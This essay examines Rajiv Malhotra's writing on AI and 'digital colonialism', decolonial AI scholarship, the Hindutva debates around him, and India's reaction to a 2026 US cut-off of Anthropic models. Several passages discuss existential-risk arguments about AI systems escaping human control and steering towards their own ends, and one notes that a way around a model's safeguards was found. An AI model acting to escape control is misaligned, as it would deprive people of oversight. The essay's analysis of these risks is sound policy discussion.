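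The same discussion contains his clearest statement about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. In the version on his website, *Indian Society of Artificial Intelligence & Law and Rajiv Malhotra discuss the role of AI*, he says AGI is "not as far away as many people might think" and that developers will approach it gradually, like someone climbing stairs. He then sets AGI aside, saying that research on it was still academic and largely open, and that he was more concerned about near-term technology that companies were starting to close off. That distinction was reasonable in 2021, but the companies now leading the field keep their most advanced work closed too.

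Malhotra does not seem to have published a view on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, or on whether AI could escape its owners' control. None of the chapter titles in his anthology *The Power of Future Machines* mentions either subject. *Delving deep into potential of Artificial Intelligence*, The Hans India's review of the 2020 book, dismisses two popular extremes, technological utopia and a takeover by "evil robots", as inadequate for understanding AI before introducing his broad definition of it.

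Malhotra has written more about consciousness, but his position on conscious machines is hard to find. In *Interview with Rajiv Malhotra by The Literature Today*, he says the 2020 book raises "the possibility of artificial consciousness as distinct from artificial intelligence", but not whether he believes it is possible. In his later book *The Battle for Consciousness Theory*, he and his co-author Manogna Sastry accuse the American writer Ken Wilber of appropriating and distorting the ideas of the Indian philosopher Sri Aurobindo. Neither of them discusses conscious machines in *Interview with Rajiv Malhotra*, which is about that book.

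Even if Malhotra thinks machines can never be conscious, that would not answer Yudkowsky and Soares, because none of their five steps mentions consciousness. They use "goal" to mean steady steering towards a result. A chess program, for example, feels no desire to win, but it defends its king, takes its opponent's pieces and beats the human playing against it. As Polcumpally noted, Malhotra already accepts that a machine could have human-like intelligence without consciousness. To reject the argument, he would have to show that such a machine could not steer towards ends of its own, or that people could always stop it. His contrast between "algorithm" and "being" shows neither, since it concerns what humans lose when they come to see themselves as machines.

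### Catching up or slowing down

Malhotra wants India to catch up with the United States and China, then leapfrog them, while many people who fear existential risk want the front-runners to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that halts the race to superintelligence.

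David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that existing companies would shape the rules for their own benefit. Someone who shares Malhotra's suspicions could say the same about countries, since India would stay behind if the United States and China agreed to slow down while they were ahead.

Would a third leading power make things more dangerous? Suppose each developer at the frontier has a probability *p* of losing control of a catastrophic system, independently of the others. With *n* developers, the chance that at least one loses control is:

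1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 5 percent, the risk is 9.8 percent with two developers and 14.3 percent with three. The 5 percent is invented. Real developers also affect one another, which probably raises the risk, because a company with a rival close behind has less time for testing. A third power would also have to join any agreement and accept inspections. The coup argument, however, favours having a third power, because no group can monopolise the most powerful AI if three countries have it.

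India can influence some rules without leading the AI race. In February 2026 it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, report that 92 countries endorsed the final declaration, including the United States and China, and that India shifted the agenda from the safety of frontier models towards access and development. The declaration is voluntary, so it doesn't show that India can restrain a developer. Singh and colleagues recommend that India seek leverage in the supply chain, such as in the packaging and testing of processors, rather than attempt what they call a "sovereignty moonshot".

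That kind of catching up carries little existential risk. A country that can run good models of its own, somewhat behind the leaders, has something to fall back on and does not push the frontier forward. But if India leapfrogged to ten or twenty years ahead of everyone else, as Malhotra hopes, it would be building systems that nobody had learned to control, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares want to prevent.

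### Whose risks count

Decolonial scholars object to existential-risk arguments for another reason. In 2017, researchers and executives met at Asilomar in California and drew up a list of principles for AI. Mohamed and colleagues say these principles focused on autonomous weapons and the safety of AGI. They call both issues critical, but complain that the principles overlooked people in the conflict zones of developing countries, who are the first to feel new threats to peace. They also say the principles did not address whose values AI would represent or how unequally its risks and benefits would fall.

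This criticism is partly unfair. The Asilomar list also calls for shared prosperity and respect for cultural diversity, and states that superintelligence should benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization". But it does not specify who decides what counts as a benefit, and a principle that everyone should gain does not give Nigerians or Indians a vote in that decision.

A related complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three preregistered online experiments, 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain saw headlines about catastrophic AI risks, immediate harms such as bias, or AI's benefits. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. Reading about catastrophe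 made them more concerned about it without lowering their concern about present harms.

The experiments are good evidence against distraction among the general public in two rich countries. They do not measure whether governments and funders, whose time and money are limited, neglect present harms. The summits suggest that governments, at least, have moved in the opposite direction. Singh and colleagues count 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration of 2023, 14 in Seoul's, six in Paris's and none in New Delhi's. Hoes and Gilardi's results also do not refute Mohamed and colleagues' main point, because a public that worries about both kinds of harm may still have no say over either.

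### The cut-off of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody but kept its other models running. It understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but it thought this method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

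The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised in exchange to find and fix security problems, tell officials about malicious use, and contribute to standards for later models.

India is Anthropic's second-largest market. The day before the order, the outsourcing company Tata Consultancy Services announced a deal to train 50,000 employees on Anthropic's models. In The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, the investor Mohandas Pai calls for a national AI fund of about $5 billion a year. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, prefers smaller and open-source models, including Chinese ones. Rakshit Kumar, citing The Economic Times, writes in *Govt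 To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the government asked its policy think tank, NITI Aayog, to find the gaps in India's self-reliance. In IANS's *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI* (2026), Tejasvi Surya, an MP from the governing Bharatiya Janata Party, said a country of India's "civilisational weight" had no alternative to sovereign AI.

Malhotra was using one of the models when it disappeared. In ThePrint's *AI bubble vs digital colonisation* (2026), he calls the episode "a living example" of India's exposure. He also argues that data centres in India would not help, because what matters is who owns the data, holds the encryption codes and understands the architecture. Pai, a former finance chief of Infosys, replied that frontier models are beyond India's means for now, since India has two gigawatts of cloud capacity to America's 40. Pai was more worried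 that American intelligence agencies could use Mythos to break into other countries' systems while India had no access to it. He offered no evidence that they had done so, but the exclusive access he fears is one of the dangers Davidson and colleagues describe.

The cut-off confirms Malhotra's claim that a foreign power can disrupt Indian work overnight, though it fits his colonial model less well. The East India Company wanted Indian revenue and trade, and Anthropic wanted Indian customers, but the US government overruled Anthropic, and American customers lost access too. India was vulnerable because it depended on the US government's consent, and keeping Indian data in India would not have changed that.

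Decolonial scholars would find the order's treatment of Anthropic's own staff as revealing as its effect on India. Its restrictions applied even to an Indian engineer in California, inside the country that Malhotra calls the coloniser. These scholars would also ask which Indians a $5 billion fund would serve, a question that Surya's appeal to civilisational weight does not address.

The speed of the order could give people who fear existential risk some encouragement, because it shows that a government can halt the use of a frontier model within hours. But the order controlled the wrong thing for their purposes. A misaligned system could be dangerous inside the laboratory before it had any customers, whatever the nationality of its users. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a transparent process set out in law. The order also gave India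 a reason to build a rival model and to distrust the next American restriction, even if safety required it.

India obtained a limited promise from the United States through diplomacy. S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's IT ministry, told Nayan Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands*, that American officials had assured him that access, "once it is provided, will not be cut off". He added that they were considering reviews of models before release. The promise covers only access already provided, so the United States could keep it and still withhold the next model.

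The economist Alicia García Herrero and Soumitra Dutta suggest a stronger form of protection in ThePrint's *India's best defence against an AI cut-off is a coalition* (2026). They think India cannot afford a frontier laboratory and propose pooling Taiwanese and South Korean computing, Gulf energy, European research, and Indian data and talent. The coalition would have bargaining power, although Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence and might not defy it over AI. If the coalition trained frontier models, it would also become another competitor in the race.

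### An Indian case for taking superintelligence seriously

Ajay Kumar's Business Standard column *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), published on the eve of Gandhi's birthday, combines Malhotra's concern about foreign control with the fear of extinction. *Ahimsa* means non-violence, and Kumar writes that few acts could be more violent than the extinction of humanity. He sees risks both in superintelligence itself and in its concentration in the United States and China. Because everyone would bear the consequences, he thinks everyone should have a voice. He offers little evidence that extinction could come within this decade beyond a warning from Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, but his proposals do not depend on that date.

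Kumar wants India to regulate AI by what it can do as well as by how people use it. A customer-service system that looks harmless might acquire the ability to find and correct a company's mistakes without human approval. He proposes capability thresholds, modelled on biosafety levels for pathogens, with stricter testing and oversight at each higher level. The IndiaAI Mission would pay for research on testing and understanding models, and regulators would have standing authority to act quickly, as they do in emergency drug approvals.

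Unlike Malhotra, Kumar thinks India can have influence without winning the race. He points to its 1.45 billion people, its digital infrastructure and its standing in the Global South, and wants it to organise countries outside the US-China axis. India could enforce his thresholds on any company that wants to sell to Indians, but not on a model that an American or Chinese laboratory keeps for its own research, where Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster could begin. For that, India would need the international technical verification that Kumar also recommends, and the United States and China would have to admit the inspectors.

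## The dispute over Hindu nationalism and Malhotra's near-absence from AI debates

Scholars who write about Rajiv Malhotra mostly discuss his politics and rarely mention AI. Their dispute with him intensified over *Snakes in the Ganga* (2022), in which he and Vijaya Viswanathan argue that American universities, led by Harvard, are recolonising India with ideas about race and caste. The book mainly criticises critical race theory, a school of thought, first developed in US law, that treats racism as built into institutions.

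Malhotra and Viswanathan argue that critical race theory descends from Marxism and blames unequal outcomes on structures that oppressors created. They say Harvard scholars then put caste in the place of race, so that Dalits correspond to Black Americans and Brahmins to white Americans. In this account, the scholars treat any gap between castes as evidence against the institution where it appears, even the Indian Institutes of Technology, the country's leading engineering colleges, and propose dismantling the institution and eventually Hinduism itself. Malhotra and Viswanathan say Indian billionaires pay for much of this work, and they compare the Indian scholars Harvard trains to sepoys, the Indian soldiers who served the East India Company.

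R. Vaidyanathan, a retired professor of finance, makes the link to AI in one sentence of his *Foreword*. He writes that Harvard is building an archive about caste and that such databases are training AI algorithms "to have an anti-India bias". This could happen, because a model picks up the slant of its training text, but he names no model or dataset. To prove it, someone would have to find the archive in a model's training data and show that it changed the model's answers about India. GPT-4 Turbo's stories overrepresent dominant castes and Hindus, a pattern that an activist archive would be unlikely to produce, though the study of those stories did not measure attitudes to India as a country.

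Decolonial AI scholars draw partly on critical race theory, so Malhotra's attack on that theory is also an attack on some of the ideas behind work that otherwise resembles his own. Even if he is right, much of that work still holds, because Quijano developed the idea of coloniality from Latin American history rather than US law.

### Sundaram's criticism and Malhotra's reply

Dheepa Sundaram, who teaches Hindu studies at the University of Denver, criticised the book in November 2022 in *The neocolonial futurism of US Hindutva*, published by The Immanent Frame. She argues that American supporters of Hindutva, the political ideology that defines India as a Hindu nation, use the language of liberation to defend a majority's power. In her account, the Hindu American Foundation, an advocacy group, does this by adopting the vocabulary of anti-racism and accusing critics of "Hinduphobia", while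 Malhotra rejects anti-racism as a Western import but keeps the word "decolonization". She says he uses it to mean taking India back for Hindus, blaming caste violence on colonial interference, and treating Muslims as outsiders.

Sundaram's best point is a question she takes from the scholar Arun Chaudhari about who counts as an insider and whose perspective is indigenous. Hindus make up about 80 percent of India's population. If only Hindus who play down caste may speak for indigenous India, decolonization silences Dalits and Muslims. But she paraphrases Malhotra's views on caste and Muslims without quoting him, so readers cannot tell how fair her summary is.

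In *Rebutting The Latest Woke Attack On Hindu Universalism By Western Academia*, Malhotra answers that Sundaram is judging India by American history. He says that blackness and whiteness are categories that grew out of particular American conflicts, and that applying them everywhere is another case of Western Universalism. Anyone who objects to treating Western ideas as universal has to take this argument seriously. It is less effective against Sundaram, because her essay is about Hindus in the United States, where prejudice against Black people is a local matter.

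Caste discrimination would still exist if people rejected the comparison with race, and Malhotra does not claim otherwise. He denies trying to censor discussion of caste violence, and points out that the longest chapter of *Snakes in the Ganga* is about the history of India's social structures and their abuses. He wants reform from within Hindu tradition, as Gandhi did. Ambedkar thought such reform could not work and left Hinduism for Buddhism in 1956.

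In the reply, Malhotra also says he is not fond of the word "Hindutva", because he thinks "Hindu dharma" is enough, but writes, "I fully support what it stands for." In his view, dharma includes the duties of Kshatriyas, the traditional order of rulers and warriors, and a Hinduism without politics would leave Hindus open to foreign rule. V. D. Savarkar, who set out the ideology of Hindutva in the 1920s, held that Hindus are a race. Malhotra rejects this, arguing that a teaching that applies to all humanity cannot belong to one race.

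Malhotra is less consistent about religious minorities. He writes that India's Muslims and Christians "came as foreign conquerors", but also that those alive today bear no responsibility for past atrocities, which answers the charge of collective blame. The claim about conquerors is wrong about most Indian Muslims and Christians, whose ancestors were Indians who converted, and it supports Sundaram's suspicion that Malhotra's idea of the indigenous leaves them out.

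Malhotra says he asked the journal for space to respond and did not get it. He published the rebuttal himself, with a list of questions for Sundaram and her colleagues, including how the histories of Dalits and Black Americans differ. Anyone who compares the two groups should answer that question.

### Can Hindu nationalists claim to be decolonising India?

The dispute extends well beyond Malhotra. In *Debunking Hindutva Appropriation of Decolonial Thought*, Annapurna Menon (2022) accuses Hindu nationalist writers of using decolonial ideas selectively. She says they equate "indigenous" with "Hindu", preserve the colonial opposition between Hindus and Muslims, ignore indigenous feminists, and treat caste as a British invention. Most of her evidence comes from J. Sai Deepak's *India that is Bharat* (2021). Walter Mignolo, a leading decolonial theorist, endorsed that book and withdrew his endorsement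 only after South Asian scholars protested, as Kira Huju (2024) recounts in *Decolonizing Indian International Relations*.

Annapurna Menon gives Malhotra only a few lines, in which she says that he equates the modern Indian state with Indian civilisation and that his work lacks rigour and does not give sources for its data. The complaint about sources is too sweeping, since his *Breaking India* (2011) has extensive notes, although these do not guarantee that his conclusions are right.

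One of her arguments resembles his. She writes that colonisers in the Americas set out to eradicate indigenous peoples, whereas the British in India relied on domination and manufactured consent, so a concept of indigeneity from the Americas can mislead when applied to India. Malhotra says much the same about American ideas of race. But they draw opposite conclusions. She wants decolonial scholars to study caste, which they have usually neglected, while he wants Indians to build a social science on Hindu thought.

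Meera Nanda partly blames postcolonial theorists for the spread of Hindu nationalism. In *India's Conservative Revolution* (Logos, 2025), she argues that India's postcolonial left spent decades dismissing secularism and scientific reason as European impositions. In her account, the left did not share the Hindu right's hostility to Muslims, but it discredited the principles that critics of Hindu nationalism need. *Meera Nanda's Postcolonial Theory and the Making of Hindu Nationalism*, a review of her book in Logos, quotes her as saying that the theorists did not light the fire alone but "enabled the fire to spread".

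She has good evidence of borrowing. At a 2017 conference on decolonising the Indian mind, Rakesh Sinha, a member of the RSS and of India's upper house, praised the postcolonial historian Dipesh Chakrabarty for declaring Europe a mere province. He told his audience to learn from such scholars despite their Marxist sympathies, just as Rama sought wisdom from the demon king Ravana.

It is harder to show that the theory helped Hindu nationalism spread. In her essay, Nanda herself traces the Hindu revival to the late nineteenth century, long before postcolonial theory existed, and most Bharatiya Janata Party voters have presumably never read Chakrabarty. She would need evidence that a stronger defence of secularism by intellectuals would have changed what politicians did or how people voted.

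Nanda also accuses Malhotra of a double standard. She says he welcomes scepticism about the West's grand narratives but considers it illegitimate when postcolonial scholars apply it to the truths of dharma. His reply to Sundaram partly supports this charge. He asks why Hindus should not have their own universalism when Chinese and Islamic scholars each claim one. So he objects to the West's monopoly on universal claims, not to universal claims as such. Varshney wants each community to put its own values into AI, so he could accept a Hindu replacement for Western values no more readily than he accepts the Western values themselves.

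In 2025, the Indian website Kafila published a series of replies to critics of decolonial thought. In one reply, *The hopeless quest for a pure incorruptible knowledge*, Nivedita Menon argues that people can use any body of ideas for the opposite of its purpose. The United States used images of liberated women soldiers while bombing Iraq, Stalin and Pol Pot claimed Marxism, and the Hindu right now claims Ambedkar. Few people conclude that feminism, Marxism or Ambedkar's thought caused the abuse.

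She says Hindu nationalists are recolonising India while claiming to decolonise it. Her examples include the criminal code that replaced the colonial one. It has a Sanskritised Hindi name that most Indians cannot understand, and it gives the state more power to suppress dissent. She also cites a development project on Great Nicobar island that would displace the Shompen, an indigenous people of about 300.

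Nivedita Menon is right that misuse does not refute a theory. But some theories may be easier to misuse than others, and Nanda complains that this one weakens the common standards people could use to recognise misuse. Menon does offer her own standard, which is that decolonisation has to make room for many traditions. A government that imposes a single tradition, whether British or Brahmin, fails to meet it.

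Huju points out that all such tests are awkward, because scholars in Europe and North America look like the intellectual authorities they criticise when they decide who may use decolonial language. People in former colonies are also entitled to make choices that those scholars dislike. She would still reject projects built on exclusion and repression, however old the injustices they invoke. By her standard, Malhotra's complaint about foreign technology companies is legitimate, because Indians have little power over them, but his support for Hindutva is much harder to defend.

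### Looking for Malhotra in AI research

Mohamed, Png and Isaac published *Decolonial AI* in July 2020, five months before Malhotra's book appeared, so nothing follows from their silence about him. Varshney's silence is more informative, because he wrote about AI and colonialism three years after the book and used Hindu philosophy to do it. His more than 150 references include about a dozen earlier works on AI and coloniality, but nothing by Malhotra.

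Varshney probably knew of Malhotra, since he cites an article by Annapurna Menon that criticises Malhotra by name. But the article does not mention Malhotra's book on AI, so Varshney may have known him only as a writer on religion and politics.

Varshney also objects that Hindutva accepted the colonisers' idea of a religion and reduced a tradition full of argument to a single faith. He therefore accuses Hindu nationalists of the same dependence on Western frameworks that Malhotra finds in India's elites. The two men describe Hinduism in similar terms but disagree about whether a political movement can represent it. Varshney takes his comparison of Hinduism to a vast library from the politician Shashi Tharoor, whom Malhotra names among those who set Hinduism against Hindutva.

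Wider searches also found little. A search of arXiv, where AI researchers post most of their papers, for Malhotra's name and the title of his book returned nothing that named him in its title or excerpt. A news search for his name and "AI" didn't either. These were single queries, and they would miss a mention in a paper's body or references. The news search also missed ThePrint's 2026 article on his debate with Mohandas Pai about the American cut-off.

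The searches did not cover LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the EA Forum, where people concerned about existential risk publish much of their work. They also did not cover the reference lists of other decolonial papers written since 2020. The evidence so far supports the claim that decolonial AI scholarship rarely cites Malhotra, but it rests heavily on one paper. His absence from existential-risk writing is a reasonable guess that nobody has properly checked.

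### Why AI scholars might not cite him

One possible reason is that Malhotra publishes outside peer review. Rupa, a commercial publisher in India, published his book, and most of his essays are on his own website. Academics often find sources through journals and other people's references, so they could easily miss him. But this cannot fully explain his absence, because Varshney cites magazine articles, a HuffPost column and Tharoor's popular book on Hinduism.

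Malhotra's politics and reputation probably matter more to decolonial scholars. Nanda calls him "better known for his harassment of scholars than for his scholarship", and others doubt his rigour. In 2015 Andrew Nicholson and Richard Fox Young of Princeton Theological Seminary accused him of plagiarising Nicholson's *Unifying Hinduism* in *Indra's Net* (2014). Malhotra replied that he had cited Nicholson about thirty times and meant no harm. He also accused Nicholson of taking ideas from Indian sources, and said he would cite those sources instead. The plagiarism accusation does not concern the AI book, but it gives cautious academics a reason to cite someone else.

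A writer's politics does not always prevent citation, though. Varshney also cites a social media post by David Frawley, an American teacher of Hinduism whom critics describe as an advocate of Hindutva. He uses it to make the minor point that Hindus can convey moral values through silence. An author may be more willing to cite such a writer for a detail about religion than for a theory of colonialism.

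Malhotra also wrote mainly for Indians. He addressed his proposals to India's ministries, universities, business leaders and gurus, so a researcher in London or California would find few recommendations to adopt or reject. People usually enter an academic debate by responding to others in it, and he does not seem to have engaged with decolonial AI scholarship or the technical literature on alignment.

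A simpler possibility is that these scholars don't need him. Mohamed and colleagues already had Kai-Fu Lee's warning about economic dependence. Malhotra's more distinctive claims, about moronization and the contrast between algorithm and being, come without experiments or a method that others could apply.

This lack of overlap is probably enough to explain why existential-risk writers leave Malhotra out. His politics probably also matters to decolonial scholars, who share his subject and have spent years arguing that people like him misuse their ideas. These are inferences, since no scholar in either field seems to have explained the omission.

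### His readers in India and the "digital colony"

Malhotra has a more receptive audience in India. The Indian Army Training Command, which oversees the army's training and doctrine, held a discussion of the 2020 book, and the Indian Society of Artificial Intelligence and Law invited him to discuss it. National newspapers reviewed it. These institutions have a real interest in the subject, and their attention shows that he reaches people beyond his own followers, though not that the army or any ministry changed a policy because of him.

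His 2023 anthology is weaker evidence of his reach, since he co-edited it and its list of contributors mostly reflects whom he could recruit, not who sought him out. Contributors include Lieutenant General P. J. S. Pannu, and one chapter presents AI as "an enabler of Western Universalism", extending Malhotra's own term to the technology.

The phrase "digital colony" has spread much more widely than Malhotra's name. At the Bengaluru Tech Summit in November 2026, Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan said that India was "exporting data and importing intelligence" and compared this to the colonial period, when India exported cotton and imported cloth, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). He thinks Indians should not be proud that their country is the largest user of ChatGPT, because their queries leave India and help to improve foreign models. Hindustan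 Times' *Sarvam AI co-founder warns India risks becoming a 'digital colony'* (2026) had reported a similar warning from him on 31 October.

Raghavan argues much as Malhotra does when he claims that Indians buy back products made from their own data, but Raghavan's remedy is more practical and doesn't appeal to civilisation. He wants AI that works in Indian languages, responds to speech, uses little mobile data, and can serve a very large population. Sarvam released a model with 105 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) earlier in 2026 and plans one with a trillion.

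He also has a product to sell. On the day of the report, Sarvam announced that outside customers could now use its "Token Factory", a service that gives developers access to Sarvam's own models and foreign ones. Sarvam promotes it as an Indian alternative that runs models on processors in India. This would keep more of the computing in the country, but customers who choose the foreign models would still depend on technology developed elsewhere.

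Business Standard does not mention Malhotra in its report of Raghavan's speech, and the resemblance between the two men's arguments has other possible explanations. Indian nationalists were using the cotton trade to explain colonial exploitation in the nineteenth century. Nandan Nilekani, under whom Raghavan worked on Aadhaar, gave his warning about colonisation three years before Malhotra's book. Malhotra and Raghavan could both have reached the phrase through that shared history. Showing that Malhotra influenced Raghavan would require a citation, a record of contact, or Raghavan's own acknowledgement.
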